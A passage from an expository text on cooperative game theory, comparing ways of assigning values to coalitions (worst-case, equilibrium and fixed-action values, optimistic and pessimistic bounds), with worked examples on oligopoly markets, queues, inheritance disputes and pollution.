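The beta values are the same. If C commits to 12 units first, A and B have no profitable reply, even though they know C's output. The order of moves and randomising make no difference here because 12 units is the most harmful output whatever the coalition does, whereas in the matrix example the most harmful plan depended on the coalition's choice.

These zeros depend on each firm being able to fill the market. Suppose instead that each firm could make at most 4 units. C could hurt A and B most by making all 4. If A and B then made q units between them, they would earn q × (8 − q), which is largest at q = 4, so the pair would be worth 16. A single firm would face up to 8 units from the other two. In that case it would earn q × (4 − q) from making q units, which is largest at q = 2, so it would be worth 4. The grand coalition would still be worth 36.

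A limit of 4 units would not constrain any firm in the ordinary equilibrium, where each makes 3, or under a joint plan where each makes 2. It still raises the value of a pair from 0 to 16. The worst-case value is sensitive to extreme actions that players may never have a reason to take, so anyone applying it needs to know what outsiders could do as well as what they normally do.

### Five axioms

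Carpente and colleagues also list five axioms for procedures that turn a strategic game into a characteristic function v, and prove that von Neumann and Morgenstern's procedure, with randomising allowed, is the only one that satisfies all five.

"Individual objectivity" requires that a player whose payoff is c whatever anyone does has value c. This rules out measures that credit players for their power over others. If player 1 always earns 0 but can destroy 10 units of player 2's income, player 1's value is still 0.

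The monotonicity axiom applies to any two games with the same players and strategies. If player i's payoff in the first game is at least as high as in the second for every combination of strategies, then i's value must also be at least as high in the first game, however the other players' payoffs differ. So if i's own payoffs are identical in both games, i's value must be identical too. The axiom therefore excludes every procedure in which i's value depends on the other players' payoffs, including those based on Nash equilibrium.

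A small game shows how an equilibrium payoff can violate monotonicity. The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff.

| Player 1's strategy | Player 2 chooses Left | Player 2 chooses Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Bottom | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Bottom, with a subsidy of 2 | 4, 0 | 2, 1 |

Without the subsidy, player 1 prefers Top whatever player 2 does. Player 2 replies with Left, and player 1 earns 3. If the subsidy replaces the second row with the third, player 1 prefers Bottom, player 2 replies with Right, and player 1 earns only 2. The subsidy lowers none of player 1's payoffs and raises his guarantee from 1 to 2, but it reduces his equilibrium earnings. Monotonicity is hard to dispute as a requirement on guarantees, but anyone who wants v(S) to predict earnings has a good reason to reject it, because real subsidies can also reduce the recipient's earnings.

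"Irrelevance of dominated strategies" requires that player i's value stay the same when a strategy is deleted, if some random mixture of i's other strategies does at least as well in every case. This rules out the alpha value without randomising. Suppose that the coalition in the earlier matrix gains a third plan, which yields 3 against Left and 2 against Right, the averages of the first two rows. The new plan adds nothing if the coalition can toss a coin to choose between those rows, but if it cannot randomise, the plan raises its guarantee from 1 to 2.

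"Irrelevance of dominated threats" applies the same idea to the other players. Deleting one of player j's strategies must not change player i's value if some mixture of j's other strategies hurts i at least as much in every case. This requirement excludes procedures that average over everything outsiders might do, or that assume outsiders will do what suits the coalition best, because removing a harmless strategy can change both results. It also excludes the beta value computed without randomising. Giving the outsiders in the matrix a third plan that always leaves the coalition with 2.5, the average of the two columns, would lower that value from 4 to 2.5.

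These four axioms concern single players. "Merge invariance" extends them to groups by requiring that a coalition have the same value as a single player who controls all its members' strategies and receives their total payoff. It rules out adjustments for size, such as a deduction for the cost of coordinating a large group.

Carpente and colleagues prove a similar theorem for the alpha value without randomising, which they recommend when mixing coordinated plans is impossible or unreasonable. They change two of the axioms. A player's strategy is now irrelevant only if a single other strategy, rather than a mixture, does at least as well in every case. A threat is irrelevant if, for each plan the coalition might choose, some other threat does at least as much harm. This threat axiom suits outsiders who see the coalition's actual plan before they reply and can choose the most harmful threat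 against it.

The value of a coalition can be quite different depending on whether players may randomise. In one example, three players each choose between two options, *a* and *b*, and everyone earns 1 if an even number of them choose *b* and nothing otherwise. A single player can guarantee an average of 1/2 by tossing a coin, and a pair can guarantee an average total of 1 the same way. Without randomising, single players and pairs can guarantee nothing. The grand coalition is worth 3 in either case.

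### The cost of computing every value

A game with n players has 2ⁿ − 1 coalitions with at least one member, and each needs its own calculation. Ten players have 1,023 coalitions and twenty have 1,048,575. For the grand coalition the calculation is a simple maximisation. For every other coalition it is a zero-sum game against the outsiders, which one can solve by linear programming, a standard method for maximising under linear constraints. In the matrix example, the problem is to find the probability p of Top that makes the guaranteed amount w as large as possible, subject to

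5p + (1 − p) ≥ w and 4(1 − p) ≥ w.

The matrices also grow quickly. If each of twenty players has only two strategies, every coalition's matrix has over a million (2²⁰) entries. Special structure can greatly reduce the work. When all players are alike, as in the three-firm market, coalitions of the same size have the same value, so n calculations are enough.

Gromova and colleagues study games in which players act continuously over a period of time, where even one of these problems can be hard to solve. They discuss two substitutes that use strategies computed in advance. In both, the members of S follow their part of the plan that maximises the grand coalition's total payoff. In the "zeta" function, the outsiders then choose strategies that minimise S's payoff. In the "eta" function, which the paper proposes as the alternative requiring the least computation, the outsiders play the strategies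 they would use in a Nash equilibrium among all the players.

| Function | Members of S | Outsiders | Optimisation problems | Equilibria to compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | Maximise their total | Minimise the total of S | 2ⁿ − 1 | None |
| Zeta | Keep to the grand coalition's plan | Minimise the total of S | 2ⁿ − 1, with fewer variables | None |
| Eta | Keep to the grand coalition's plan | Play their equilibrium strategies | 1 | 1 |

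The zeta function is superadditive. It never exceeds the alpha value, because S uses a fixed plan instead of its best one, so it is a safe lower estimate of the guarantee. The eta function is not superadditive in general and can be far from the guarantee, although Gromova and colleagues describe it as a reduced version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's function. Suppose the three firms' joint plan is to make 2 units each. If A and B keep to it while C makes its equilibrium output of 3, the total is 7 units, the price is 5 and the pair earns 20. A single firm that makes 2 units while the others make 3 each earns 8. The alpha value is 0 in both cases.

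The result can also depend on which joint plan is used. The three firms earn 36 whenever their total output is 6, however they divide it. If the plan has A make all 6 units, A's eta value falls from 8 to 0, because the other two firms together make another 6 and the price drops to zero. Gromova and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the best joint plan and the equilibrium are unique.

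In their main example, countries earn revenue from activities that pollute, and each suffers from the total accumulated pollution. Their formulas imply that if the countries are identical, a coalition's eta value is above its alpha value when there is one outsider, equal to it when there are two, and below it when there are three or more. In the last case, the eta value is less than the coalition can guarantee itself. Its members continue to limit their emissions for the benefit of countries that no longer do the same for them.

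### Strategies that change the coalitional game

Recent work applies the same calculation to a broader class of problems. Fiestras-Janeiro, García-Jurado and colleagues (2024), in *On benefits of cooperation under strategic power*, consider situations in which the players' strategies determine a whole characteristic function instead of a list of payoffs. Write V(p, r)(S) for the value of S when its members choose p and the outsiders choose r. Their "maxmin procedure" assigns S the value

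maxₚ minᵣ V(p, r)(S).

They show that a version of the five axioms for the case without randomising singles out this procedure too.

In one of the paper's examples, three heirs share €3 million. Heirs 1 and 2 can jointly sue for the whole inheritance, which costs each of the three heirs €0.25 million. Heir 3 can respond, which costs each of them another €0.25 million. Heirs 1 and 2 would then keep €2 million, and the last million would be split three ways. If heirs 1 and 2 sue as a coalition, the worst case is that heir 3 responds, and they can count on €2 million minus €1 million in costs. The pair's value is therefore €1 million, although the heirs would do better to settle and avoid the legal fees. The paper gives each heir acting alone a value of 0, but the procedure as defined gives heir 3 a value of −€0.25 million, because the other two can sue and leave him with costs even if he does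 not respond.

Another of their examples involves three companies whose projects would cost 100, 200 and 300 million euros. Each larger project includes the smaller ones, so a group pays only for its largest. Company 1 can apply for a subsidy that lowers the cost of each project by 10 million. A coalition that includes company 1 can be sure of the subsidy, but companies 2 and 3 cannot count on it without company 1. The guaranteed cost is therefore 300 million for companies 2 and 3 together and 290 million for all three. Taking the subsidy for granted would make both figures 290 million and give company 1 no credit for obtaining it. With the guaranteed costs, company 1's share under the Shapley value is about 23.3 million instead of 30 million.

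## Would outsiders really do their worst?

In games that are not zero-sum, outsiders who harm a coalition usually hurt themselves too. They may then have no reason to do it, and the coalition has no reason to expect it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern knew of this problem, and it is still the main objection to the worst-case value.

### A split that one firm would refuse

Suppose C closes down and leaves the three-firm market to A and B. Without an agreement, each firm makes 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16. With a binding agreement, they make 6 units in total and earn 36 between them.

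Each firm's worst-case value is still 0, because the other can flood the market with 12 units. The core therefore contains every division of the 36 in which neither firm has a negative share, including one that gives 2 to A and 34 to B. By the core's standard, A has no reason to reject this division, although it could walk away and earn 16.

B would have to make at least 8 units against A's 4 to hold A to zero after A leaves, and B would lose its own 16. If A thinks that B will do this with probability p and otherwise make its usual 4 units, leaving is worth 16 × (1 − p) to A, which is more than 2 unless p is at least 7/8.

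Ray makes the same argument about two competing firms in general. Under weak assumptions, one firm can always push the other's profit to zero, so the core based on worst-case values contains every efficient division that leaves neither firm with a loss. Ray sees no reason why outsiders should behave in such a "bloodthirsty fashion", or why a coalition should fear that they will. A firm can break off negotiations and credibly expect its ordinary equilibrium profit, so no agreement that gives it less can be binding. In the example, this leaves only divisions that give each firm between 16 and 20. Ray adds that a similar criticism applies to the core based on beta values, which are also zero here.

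The market has a second equilibrium, in which both firms make 12 units and earn nothing, but this doesn't make the threat to flood the market credible. Neither firm can gain by changing its output alone, yet making 12 units never earns a firm more than making 4, and it earns less whenever the other firm makes fewer than 8. The second equilibrium also disappears if production costs anything, because a firm whose rival makes 12 units would then make none, and the rival would do better to cut back.

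### A guarantee is not a forecast

Defenders of the worst-case value can answer that it measures what A can secure without trusting B or knowing what B wants, and does not predict what B will do. In this market that amount is zero. The value correctly measures what a coalition can guarantee itself in every game.

Worst-case values cause a problem when the core is used to decide which agreements are stable. The condition x(S) ≥ v(S) is meant to ensure that S has no reason to leave. If v(S) is a worst-case value, the condition ensures only that S cannot be certain of gaining by leaving, and people often leave an agreement because they will probably gain.

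A core based on guarantees is therefore more reliable about the divisions it excludes than about those it includes. A coalition S that receives less than v(S) can do better on its own at no risk, but one that receives more may still have a good reason to leave. In the two-firm market the guarantees exclude very little, since every efficient division without a negative share is in the core.

### Commitments made in advance

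B might be able to make its threat credible before the negotiations start. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a bargainer may gain by worsening his own options. A general who burns the bridges behind him convinces the enemy that his troops will not retreat. The tactic works if the commitment cannot be undone, or if undoing it would hurt the bargainer badly.

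Suppose B signs an enforceable contract with someone else to flood the market unless A accepts 2. Once A learns of the contract, it does better to accept. B does not have to make the punishment certain. Schelling found that a modest probability of retaliation may be enough to deter an opponent. If B wants A to accept 14, for example, it can commit to flooding the market with probability 1/8 if A refuses. A then expects 7/8 × 16 = 14 from leaving, which is no more than it gets by accepting.

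But A can make the same commitment against B, and if neither gives way, both earn nothing. Commitment supports a split of 34–2 as well as one of 2–34. This gives some reason to take seriously the wide range of divisions that the zero guarantees allow, but only where players can bind themselves to an act they would later regret and can tell the other side in time.

### Punishment in repeated games

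Threats are also more credible if the same players will meet again. Aumann's *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information* (1960) restates a theorem he proved in 1959 about a game that the same players repeat forever. He calls the infinite sequence of rounds the supergame. A strategy is a rule for what to do in each round, given what happened in all the earlier ones, and a player's payoff is the long-run average per round.

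The theorem concerns strong equilibria, in which no coalition can make all its members better off by changing their strategies while outsiders keep theirs the same. This extends Nash's condition from single players to groups. The outsiders' strategies may include punishments. The average payoffs in these equilibria are exactly those in the beta-core of the original game, the core based on beta-effectiveness.

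The beta-core appears here because of what each side can learn during a long sequence of rounds:

1. Take a list of payoffs in the beta-core, and suppose that a coalition S stops playing its part. The outsiders have some plan, possibly random, against which S cannot give all its members more than they had. They use this plan in every later round. S can work out what they are doing and choose its best reply, but even that reply does not make all its members better off.
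2. Now take a list that is not in the beta-core because some coalition S has a better reply to every plan of the outsiders. The outsiders' strategy for the supergame is fixed, so S can calculate which plan they will use in each round and reply to it. No punishment can deter S.

In the two-firm market, repetition can support even the split that A would refuse in a single negotiation, without side payments. If A makes a third of a unit each month and B makes 5⅔, the price is 6, and they earn 2 and 34. In any one month A could instead make about 3.2 units and earn about 10. If B then floods the market in every later month, A's long-run average falls to zero, because the one-time gain of about 8 has no effect on an average over infinitely many months. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences uses such flooding as an example of how firms can punish a cartel member that produces too much.

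The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The original game must have finitely many strategies and no chance moves, and it must be repeated forever. Players must care only about their long-run average payoff and be able to base their choices on what others did before. Some games have no strong equilibrium even when repeated.

The theorem also does not require that the outsiders would want to carry out the punishment. In an equilibrium the threat works, so nobody bears the cost of acting on it. If A did break the agreement, flooding the market for five months would be enough to wipe out A's gain, since A would lose 10 in ordinary earnings, but B would lose 5 × 34 = 170.

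Aumann and Shapley, and separately Ariel Rubinstein, addressed this problem in the 1970s. They required that punishing be worthwhile whenever the occasion arises, and that players have a reason to punish anyone who fails to punish. They found that this requirement excludes none of the equilibrium payoffs when players deviate only individually and do not discount the future. A player's long-run average payoff is then unaffected by a brief gain from deviating or by the losses from punishing someone for a limited time.

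Once players value early payoffs more than late ones, the cost of punishing matters. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that the set of outcomes that credible punishments can support may then be considerably smaller. Suppose that a payoff next month is worth δ times the same payoff today. The firms might agree to make 3 units each and earn 18, and threaten to go back to 4 units each if either one cheats. This threat is credible because making 4 units is what each firm would do anyway. A cheat would make 4.5 units, earn 20.25 once and then earn 16 a month. Cheating does not pay if

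18/(1 − δ) ≥ 20.25 + 16δ/(1 − δ),

which holds when δ is at least 9/17, or about 0.53. James Friedman proved a general result of this kind in 1971. But the same mild threat cannot hold A to 2, because A would welcome a return to 16. An agreement that gives a firm less than its ordinary profit needs a harsher punishment.

In some games, a player gives up little or nothing by inflicting the harshest punishment. In a two-player example from Aumann, player 1 can stop at once, which gives him 2 and player 2 1, or let player 2 choose between (6, 0) and (0, 6). If they repeat the game, player 1 can always let player 2 choose, and player 2 can alternate between the two outcomes, for an average of 3 each. If player 2 starts to take the 6 every time, player 1 can stop at once in every later round and hold player 2 to 1. Stopping is the worst player 1 can do to player 2 and also the best he can do for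 himself, since he would get 0 by letting player 2 choose. The players would therefore earn their guarantees of 2 and 1 without an agreement, even if they met only once.

Repetition is thus a good argument for the worst-case value when patient players meet often and can see what the others did, but a weak one for a single negotiation. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, cooperation in repeated games is harder to sustain when there are many players, when they meet infrequently, when the time horizon is short, when the relationship is likely to end, or when players see what others have done only after a delay.

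### When self-interest is already the worst case

The objection does not arise in zero-sum games, or when voters divide a fixed prize by majority. A minority of voters can secure nothing, because the outsiders want the whole prize and have the votes to take it.

In votes on policies, outsiders may or may not do their worst. In the earlier example, the first policy was worth 10 each to voters 1 and 2, and the second was worth 15 to voter 3. If voter 2 is alone, voters 1 and 3 together gain 15 from the second policy and 10 from the first, so they choose the second and voter 2 gets nothing, which is also voter 2's worst case. But if the second policy were worth only 8 to voter 3, voters 1 and 3 would prefer the first and voter 2 would get 10. Voter 2's worst-case value would still be 0, because voters 1 and 3 could choose the second policy, although they would get 2 less by doing so.

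The assumption that outsiders do their worst is safer in exchange. As in the sale of the house, the worst they can do is refuse to trade, so a coalition can guarantee itself whatever it can achieve by redistributing its members' goods. Ray lists several other situations where a characteristic function works well because coalitions do not affect one another. In one, a group pays for a public good that only its members use, and in another, a group's output depends only on its members' abilities.

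Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik called a game a "c-game" if its characteristic function represents it adequately. Constant-sum games, where the payoffs always add up to the same number, are c-games. So are games in which people can cooperate with others or ignore them, but cannot affect them in any other way.

The characteristic function alone is not enough to tell whether a game is a c-game. In the two-firm market, each firm has a worst-case value of 0 and the pair has a value of 36. A seller and a buyer who can gain 36 by trading have the same values, if each measures the gain from what they have at the start. The buyer could reasonably consider an offer of 2, because he gains nothing without a deal. A firm is also guaranteed only 0, but it would have reason to refuse 2 because it would earn 16 without a deal.

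Even with the same firms, whether a coalition should expect more than it can guarantee itself can depend on how they compete. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes firms that sell the same product at the same constant unit cost and compete on price, with all customers buying from the cheapest. If the firms compete only once, the price falls to cost and nobody makes a profit. A coalition that leaves out even one firm can therefore guarantee itself nothing and should expect nothing, because ordinary competition from the outsider is enough to eliminate its profit. When firms compete by choosing quantities, as A and B do, the coalition can still guarantee itself nothing, but it would make a profit under ordinary competition.

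### When a coalition does not know what outsiders want

To compute its guarantee, a coalition must know its own payoffs and what the outsiders are able to do, but not the outsiders' payoffs. This is useful when the outsiders' aims are unclear. B might, for example, be willing to lose money for a while to drive A out of business. A also has good reason to plan for the worst case if it has debts that it must be able to pay whatever happens.

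Most coalitions know more than this. If A and B meet only once and A knows that B wants to earn as much as possible, A can rule out a flood and still be cautious about what else B might do. Ata Atay and Christian Trudeau develop this approach in *Optimistic and pessimistic approaches for cooperative games*, a 2024 preprint published in revised form in a journal in 2026. In their model, the outsiders act together to maximise their own total benefit, but the coalition doesn't know whether it will choose before or after them.

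Atay and Trudeau study feasibility externalities, where outsiders' actions affect which actions a coalition can take but not what it earns from each one. The externalities are negative if outsiders leave the coalition with fewer options, and positive if they leave it with more. A coalition that chooses first has the options it would have if the outsiders did nothing. If it chooses last, the outsiders have already picked what is best for them, and the coalition picks the best option then available. When several choices are tied as best for the outsiders, the pessimistic value uses the one that is worst for the coalition.

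This order of choice differs from the one imagined for the alpha and beta values. Moving second helped there, but it hurts when externalities are negative, because the first mover has already taken the best options. The paper also has the outsiders move first in its alpha game, which reverses the order used earlier for the alpha value.

### The queue

A queue is one of Atay and Trudeau's main cases. Several people each have one job for a machine that processes one job per period, and each person has a fixed cost per period of waiting. Suppose this cost is 6 for Ana, 4 for Ben and 2 for Carl, and that each person's wait includes the period in which their own job is processed. The order Ana, Ben, Carl gives the lowest total cost, 6 + 8 + 6 = 20. A coalition's value is minus its total waiting cost.

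| Coalition | Cost if served first | Cost if served last |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 18 |
| Ben | 4 | 12 |
| Carl | 2 | 6 |
| Ana and Ben | 14 | 24 |
| Ana and Carl | 10 | 18 |
| Ben and Carl | 8 | 14 |
| All three | 20 | 20 |

If Ana is served last, Ben and Carl take the first two periods because they want to finish early. Outsiders who wanted to hurt her would take the same two periods. In a queue, then, self-interested outsiders do the same harm as hostile ones, so the worst-case assumption is justified even when outsiders have no spite.

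In their preprint, Atay and Trudeau examine whether choosing first and choosing last are a coalition's best and worst cases. A coalition might do better, or worse, if some of its members chose before the outsiders and the others afterwards. They prove that with negative externalities, as in the queue, no such arrangement gives the coalition less than choosing last or more than choosing first. In the journal version, they define the two bounds as the values of choosing first and choosing last.

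A division that gives no coalition more than its optimistic value also gives every coalition at least its pessimistic value. The outsiders' choice when they go first and the coalition's choice when it goes last together form a plan that everyone could carry out, so the outsiders' optimistic value and the coalition's pessimistic value add up to no more than v(N). If the outsiders receive no more than their optimistic value, at least the coalition's pessimistic value is left over. In the queue, Ben and Carl together must bear a cost of at least 8, so Ana bears at most 12 of the 20, well below the 18 she would face if served last.

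With negative externalities, some division always respects both bounds. One such division results when everyone follows the most efficient plan and no one makes payments. Ana, Ben and Carl then bear their own waiting costs of 6, 8 and 6. No coalition does better under this division than it would by choosing first, because a coalition that chose first could have chosen its part of the efficient plan.

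The choice of bound still affects how the costs are divided. The Shapley value assigns costs of 9 to Ana, 7 to Ben and 4 to Carl when calculated from the optimistic values, and 12, 7 and 1 when calculated from the pessimistic values. In the second division, Carl pays even less than the 2 he would pay if he were served first. Both divisions give every coalition at least its pessimistic value, but only the first also stays within the optimistic limits.

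### Where hostile and self-interested outsiders differ

Another of Atay and Trudeau's examples shows how much the two assumptions can differ. Three people share a production facility where the first unit is free, the second costs 1, the third costs 2 and so on, so whoever consumes first gets the cheap units. Person 1 values a first unit at 6 and a second at 3. Person 2 values a first unit at 12 and a second at 6. Person 3 values a first unit at 12, a second at 8 and a third at 4. Further units are worth nothing to them.

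| Coalition | Outsiders hostile | Chooses last, outsiders self-interested | Chooses first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 0 | 9 | 17 |
| 3 | 0 | 11 | 21 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 12 | 21 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 17 | 24 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 24 | 32 |
| All three | 34 | 34 | 34 |

Hostile outsiders can always buy so many units that the next one is too expensive for the coalition. To keep person 1 from gaining 1, for instance, persons 2 and 3 would have to buy a sixth unit that costs them 5 and is worth nothing to them. Atay and Trudeau conclude that the hostile values are too pessimistic, because they rest on threats that are not credible. The values for choosing last are still cautious, but they differ between coalitions whose hostile values are equally low.

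With positive externalities, outsiders do the most harm by doing nothing. The guarantee against hostile outsiders then equals the value of choosing first, and Atay and Trudeau prove that this is also the pessimistic value. But choosing last is not always the best case. Suppose that the first unit costs 14, the next three cost 9, 7 and 3, and every later unit costs 1. Persons 2 and 3 gain 8 together if they choose first. They also gain 8 if they choose last, because person 1 buys nothing when the first unit costs 14. They can do better if person 3 chooses before person 1 and person 2 chooses after. Person 3 buys three units at a loss of 6, and person 1 then buys the next two. Person 2 can now buy two units at 1 each and gain 16, so the pair gains 10 in total.

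Even if outsiders are assumed to act in their own interest, a coalition's value can still be very low. In a river-sharing problem where everyone always wants more water, outsiders who choose first take all the water they can reach, so a coalition that does not include the last user downstream is worth nothing. Atay and Trudeau compare this with a legal doctrine that gives each user a right to the water entering its own territory, which raises the lower bounds on coalitions' values. So whether outsiders may choose first can depend on property rights as well as on their aims.

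Their theorems do not apply directly to the market with A and B, where one firm's output lowers the other's revenue without limiting what the other can produce. Atay and Trudeau note that such direct externalities allow several definitions of the two bounds. For example, the firms could choose in turn, with the first anticipating the second's best reply. If B goes first, it makes 6 units and A replies with 3. The price is then 3, so B earns 18 and A earns 9. Under this definition, a firm is worth 9 if it chooses last and 18 if it chooses first, with the ordinary profit of 16 in between. Even the pessimistic value of 9 rules out the 2–34 split.

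## Values that assume outsiders carry on as before

A firm that refuses a share of 2 in the two-firm market is probably not thinking about the worst its rival could do. It compares the offer with the 16 it would earn if the rival went on producing as usual. The fixed-action value extends this reasoning to every coalition. If r̄ is the plan that the outsiders are already following, then

v(S) = maxₚ U(p, r̄).

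The coalition still maximises its total, but the outsiders no longer choose r to hurt it. Hostile outsiders could also have chosen r̄, so the fixed-action value is never below the alpha or beta value, as Gromova and colleagues prove.

### What stays the same

The definition does not specify what the outsiders were doing before. In the equilibrium version, they keep to their actions in the Nash equilibrium of the game without agreements. Petrosjan and Zaccour (2003) introduced this version in *Time-consistent Shapley value allocation of pollution cost reduction*. One first computes the equilibrium, then finds each coalition's best joint plan against the outsiders' equilibrium actions. A single player's value is its equilibrium payoff, because no player can do better by changing its actions alone.

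In the agreement version, S leaves an existing agreement while the outsiders keep to it, which is the case a coalition would consider if it were tempted to cheat.

The grouping version holds only the outsiders' grouping fixed and applies to partition functions. Under this "projection" rule, when S leaves, the players it leaves behind in each group stay together. Abe and Funaki (2018), in *The Projective Core of Symmetric Games with Externalities*, give an example with five players in the groups {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5}. If players 2 and 3 leave to form a pair, the new groups are {1}, {2, 3} and {4, 5}, and the pair's value is what the partition function assigns it in that arrangement. A coalition's value therefore depends on how the players were grouped before, unlike under a rule where all outsiders split up or all of them merge.

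All three versions are myopic because they describe only the moment after the coalition has acted. Abe and Funaki call the projection rule "the most myopic reaction" because it captures the situation before anyone else responds. Ray and Vohra (2013), in *Coalition Formation*, also assume that when some members leave a group, the rest stay together at first, but they do not presume that the new grouping will last.

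The versions can give very different numbers. *The γ-Core and Coalition Formation* (Chander 2003) gives an example in which three identical countries produce goods and pollute. A country that emits e produces √e, and every unit emitted costs each country 1. Each country's payoff is √e minus total emissions plus ¼. The table below multiplies payoffs by 72 to give whole numbers. A country that considers only itself emits 1/4. Two countries that act together emit 1/16 each, and three emit 1/36 each. On this scale, each country earns 0 in the equilibrium and 24 under the joint plan of all three. The agreement and grouping versions assume that the coalition is leaving this joint plan.

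| Coalition | Outsiders keep their equilibrium emissions | Outsiders keep their grouping | Outsiders keep their agreed emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One country | 0 | 27 | 32 |
| Two countries | 18 | 18 | 50 |
| All three | 72 | 72 | 72 |

A single country emits 1/4 in every column, and its value differs only because the other two each emit 1/4, 1/16 or 1/36. If it gets 24 under the agreement, it would gain by leaving according to the grouping and agreement versions but not according to the equilibrium version. The worst-case value is no help in this example because nothing limits how much an outsider can emit, so a coalition cannot guarantee itself any amount.

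### The three-firm market

Suppose first that the firms have no agreement and make 3 units each. If A and B form a coalition and together make q units while C stays at 3, they earn q × (9 − q). They earn the most at q = 4.5, where their joint profit is 20.25, up from 18. A firm acting alone faces 6 units from the other two and can earn at most 9, its equilibrium profit.

Suppose all three firms have agreed to make 2 units each and earn 12 each. If A and B leave the agreement while C stays at 2, a joint output of q earns them q × (10 − q), which reaches its maximum of 25 at q = 5. If A leaves alone, it faces 4 units from B and C, doubles its own output to 4 and earns 16.

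| Coalition | Worst case | Outsiders stay at 3 units each | Outsiders stay at 2 units each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | 0 | 9 | 16 |
| Two firms | 0 | 20.25 | 25 |
| All three | 36 | 36 | 36 |

The grouping version implies that B and C stay together if A leaves, but it does not specify how much they then produce, so it does not give a number here without a further assumption.

The last column also depends on how the agreement divides production. If A made all 6 units and paid B and C to make none, A could leave and keep the full 36, but if B left, it would face A's 6 units and earn 9. The agreement version therefore produces a separate characteristic function for each agreement. The equilibrium version has a similar problem when a game has several equilibria. For example, if the firms were in the equilibrium where each makes 12 units, the fixed-action values of single firms and pairs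 would all be zero.

### Strong equilibrium

Aumann's strong equilibrium, introduced earlier for repeated games, is a test of this kind. In symbols, a combination of strategies s passes if no coalition S has a joint plan p with

uᵢ(p, s₋S) > uᵢ(s) for every i in S,

where s₋S stands for the outsiders' strategies in s. Suppose that three drivers earn 1 each if they all use the same side of the road and nothing otherwise. If they all keep right, no group of them can gain by switching, so this is a strong equilibrium.

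With side payments, a deviation only needs to raise the coalition's total, since the winners can compensate the losers. Chakrabarti and colleagues use this stricter definition, which requires every coalition to earn its fixed-action value at s, the highest total it can get against the others' strategies in s.

The test is hard to pass because it applies to single players and to the grand coalition, so a strong equilibrium must be a Nash equilibrium and must also leave no way for everyone to gain together. The three-firm market has no strong equilibrium. In the equilibrium with 3 units each, A and B can cut back to 2.25 units each and raise their individual profits from 9 to about 10.1. In the equilibria with a price of zero, all three firms would gain by making 2 units each.

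In a repeated game, the outsiders' strategies can include punishments, so their actions may change even though their strategies do not. The fixed-action value instead holds their actions constant.

### Less computation

The equilibrium version became popular largely because it is easy to compute. *A friendly computable characteristic function* (Reddy and Zaccour, 2014) gives the example of a climate model with more than a million variables and 16 world regions, which can form 65,535 coalitions. If outsiders respond to each coalition in their own interest, every coalition except the grand coalition requires a new equilibrium. Reddy and Zaccour consider it nearly impossible to compute all 65,534.

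If outsiders stay at their equilibrium actions, only one equilibrium has to be computed. Each remaining value comes from maximising over the actions of the coalition's own members. Gromova and colleagues count 2ⁿ − n − 1 of these maximisations for n players, since the equilibrium already gives the values of single players. That is 65,519 for the 16 regions, but each problem is much easier. With only two players, the equilibrium and the joint maximum give every value. Gromova and Plekhanova use this shortcut for a developed and a developing country in *A Differential Game of Pollution Control*.

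The equilibrium version also avoids assuming, without explanation, that outsiders are hostile. Gromova and colleagues call them "neutral" because they neither help the coalition nor try to harm it.

### When outsiders would rather change

An outsider's equilibrium action is its best reply to what the members of S did before, but may not be its best reply once they act differently. Reddy and Zaccour acknowledge that this is the main drawback of their method.

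In the three-firm market, the fixed-action value of the coalition of A and B is 20.25, which they earn by cutting their joint output from 6 units to 4.5 while C keeps producing 3. The cut raises the price from 3 to 4.5, and C can then earn more by raising its output to 3.75. If it does, the price falls to 3.75 and A and B earn about 16.9, less than the 18 they earned before they formed a coalition.

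The same thing happens if A and B leave the agreement under which each of the three makes 2 units. If A and B make 5 units between them, C would want to make 3.5 instead of 2, which would reduce A and B's joint earnings from 25 to 17.5. When A leaves alone and makes 4 units, the result depends on whether B and C remain a coalition. Their joint output of 4 is already their best joint reply, so A can keep earning 16 if they stay together. If they split up, each will want to produce more.

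For a broad class of pollution games, Reddy and Zaccour prove that the fixed-action value is at least as high as the value against outsiders who each respond separately. In these games, damage may rise more steeply as pollution accumulates, so when a coalition cuts its emissions, an extra unit may do less harm to an outsider, which may then emit more. The fixed-action value leaves out this response.

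### Superadditivity can fail

Reddy and Zaccour also prove that the equilibrium version is superadditive in these pollution games. Forming a coalition never raises total emissions above their equilibrium level, so it does not harm the players outside. Gromova and colleagues report that superadditivity can fail in other games.

Fixed-action values can violate superadditivity when a coalition's plan hurts outsiders. Suppose two farmers can each dig a drainage ditch. A ditch costs its owner 3, is worth 2 to each farmer and does 5 worth of damage to a neighbour downstream, who can do nothing about it. A farmer acting alone would pay 3 to gain 2, so in equilibrium nobody digs and everyone's payoff is 0. The two farmers together would dig both ditches and gain 8 − 6 = 2. All three together would dig none, because the damage exceeds the gain. The fixed-action values are therefore 2 for the two farmers,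 0 for the neighbour and 0 for all three, and superadditivity fails because 2 + 0 is more than 0.

The problem comes from the neighbour's value, which assumes that the farmers will go on acting separately, although their own value is based on what they can do together. The neighbour's worst-case value is −10, which takes both ditches into account, and superadditivity holds.

The agreement version fails the test even in the three-firm market. Two firms are worth 16 + 16 = 32 separately but only 25 as a pair. A pair and a single firm are worth 25 + 16 = 41, although all three can earn no more than 36. Each value assumes that everyone else keeps to the agreement. These assumptions cannot all be true if every firm leaves.

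In *Superadditive extension of characteristic functions for cooperative differential games*, Gromova and Marova present a game played over time in which the equilibrium version is not superadditive, and they construct a superadditive function from it. One way to do this is to assign a coalition the highest total value its members would have if they split into smaller coalitions. Gromova and colleagues apply this method to their eta function. For the farmers and their neighbour, it would raise the value of all three from 0 to 2, though they cannot earn that much.

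### When the assumption is reasonable

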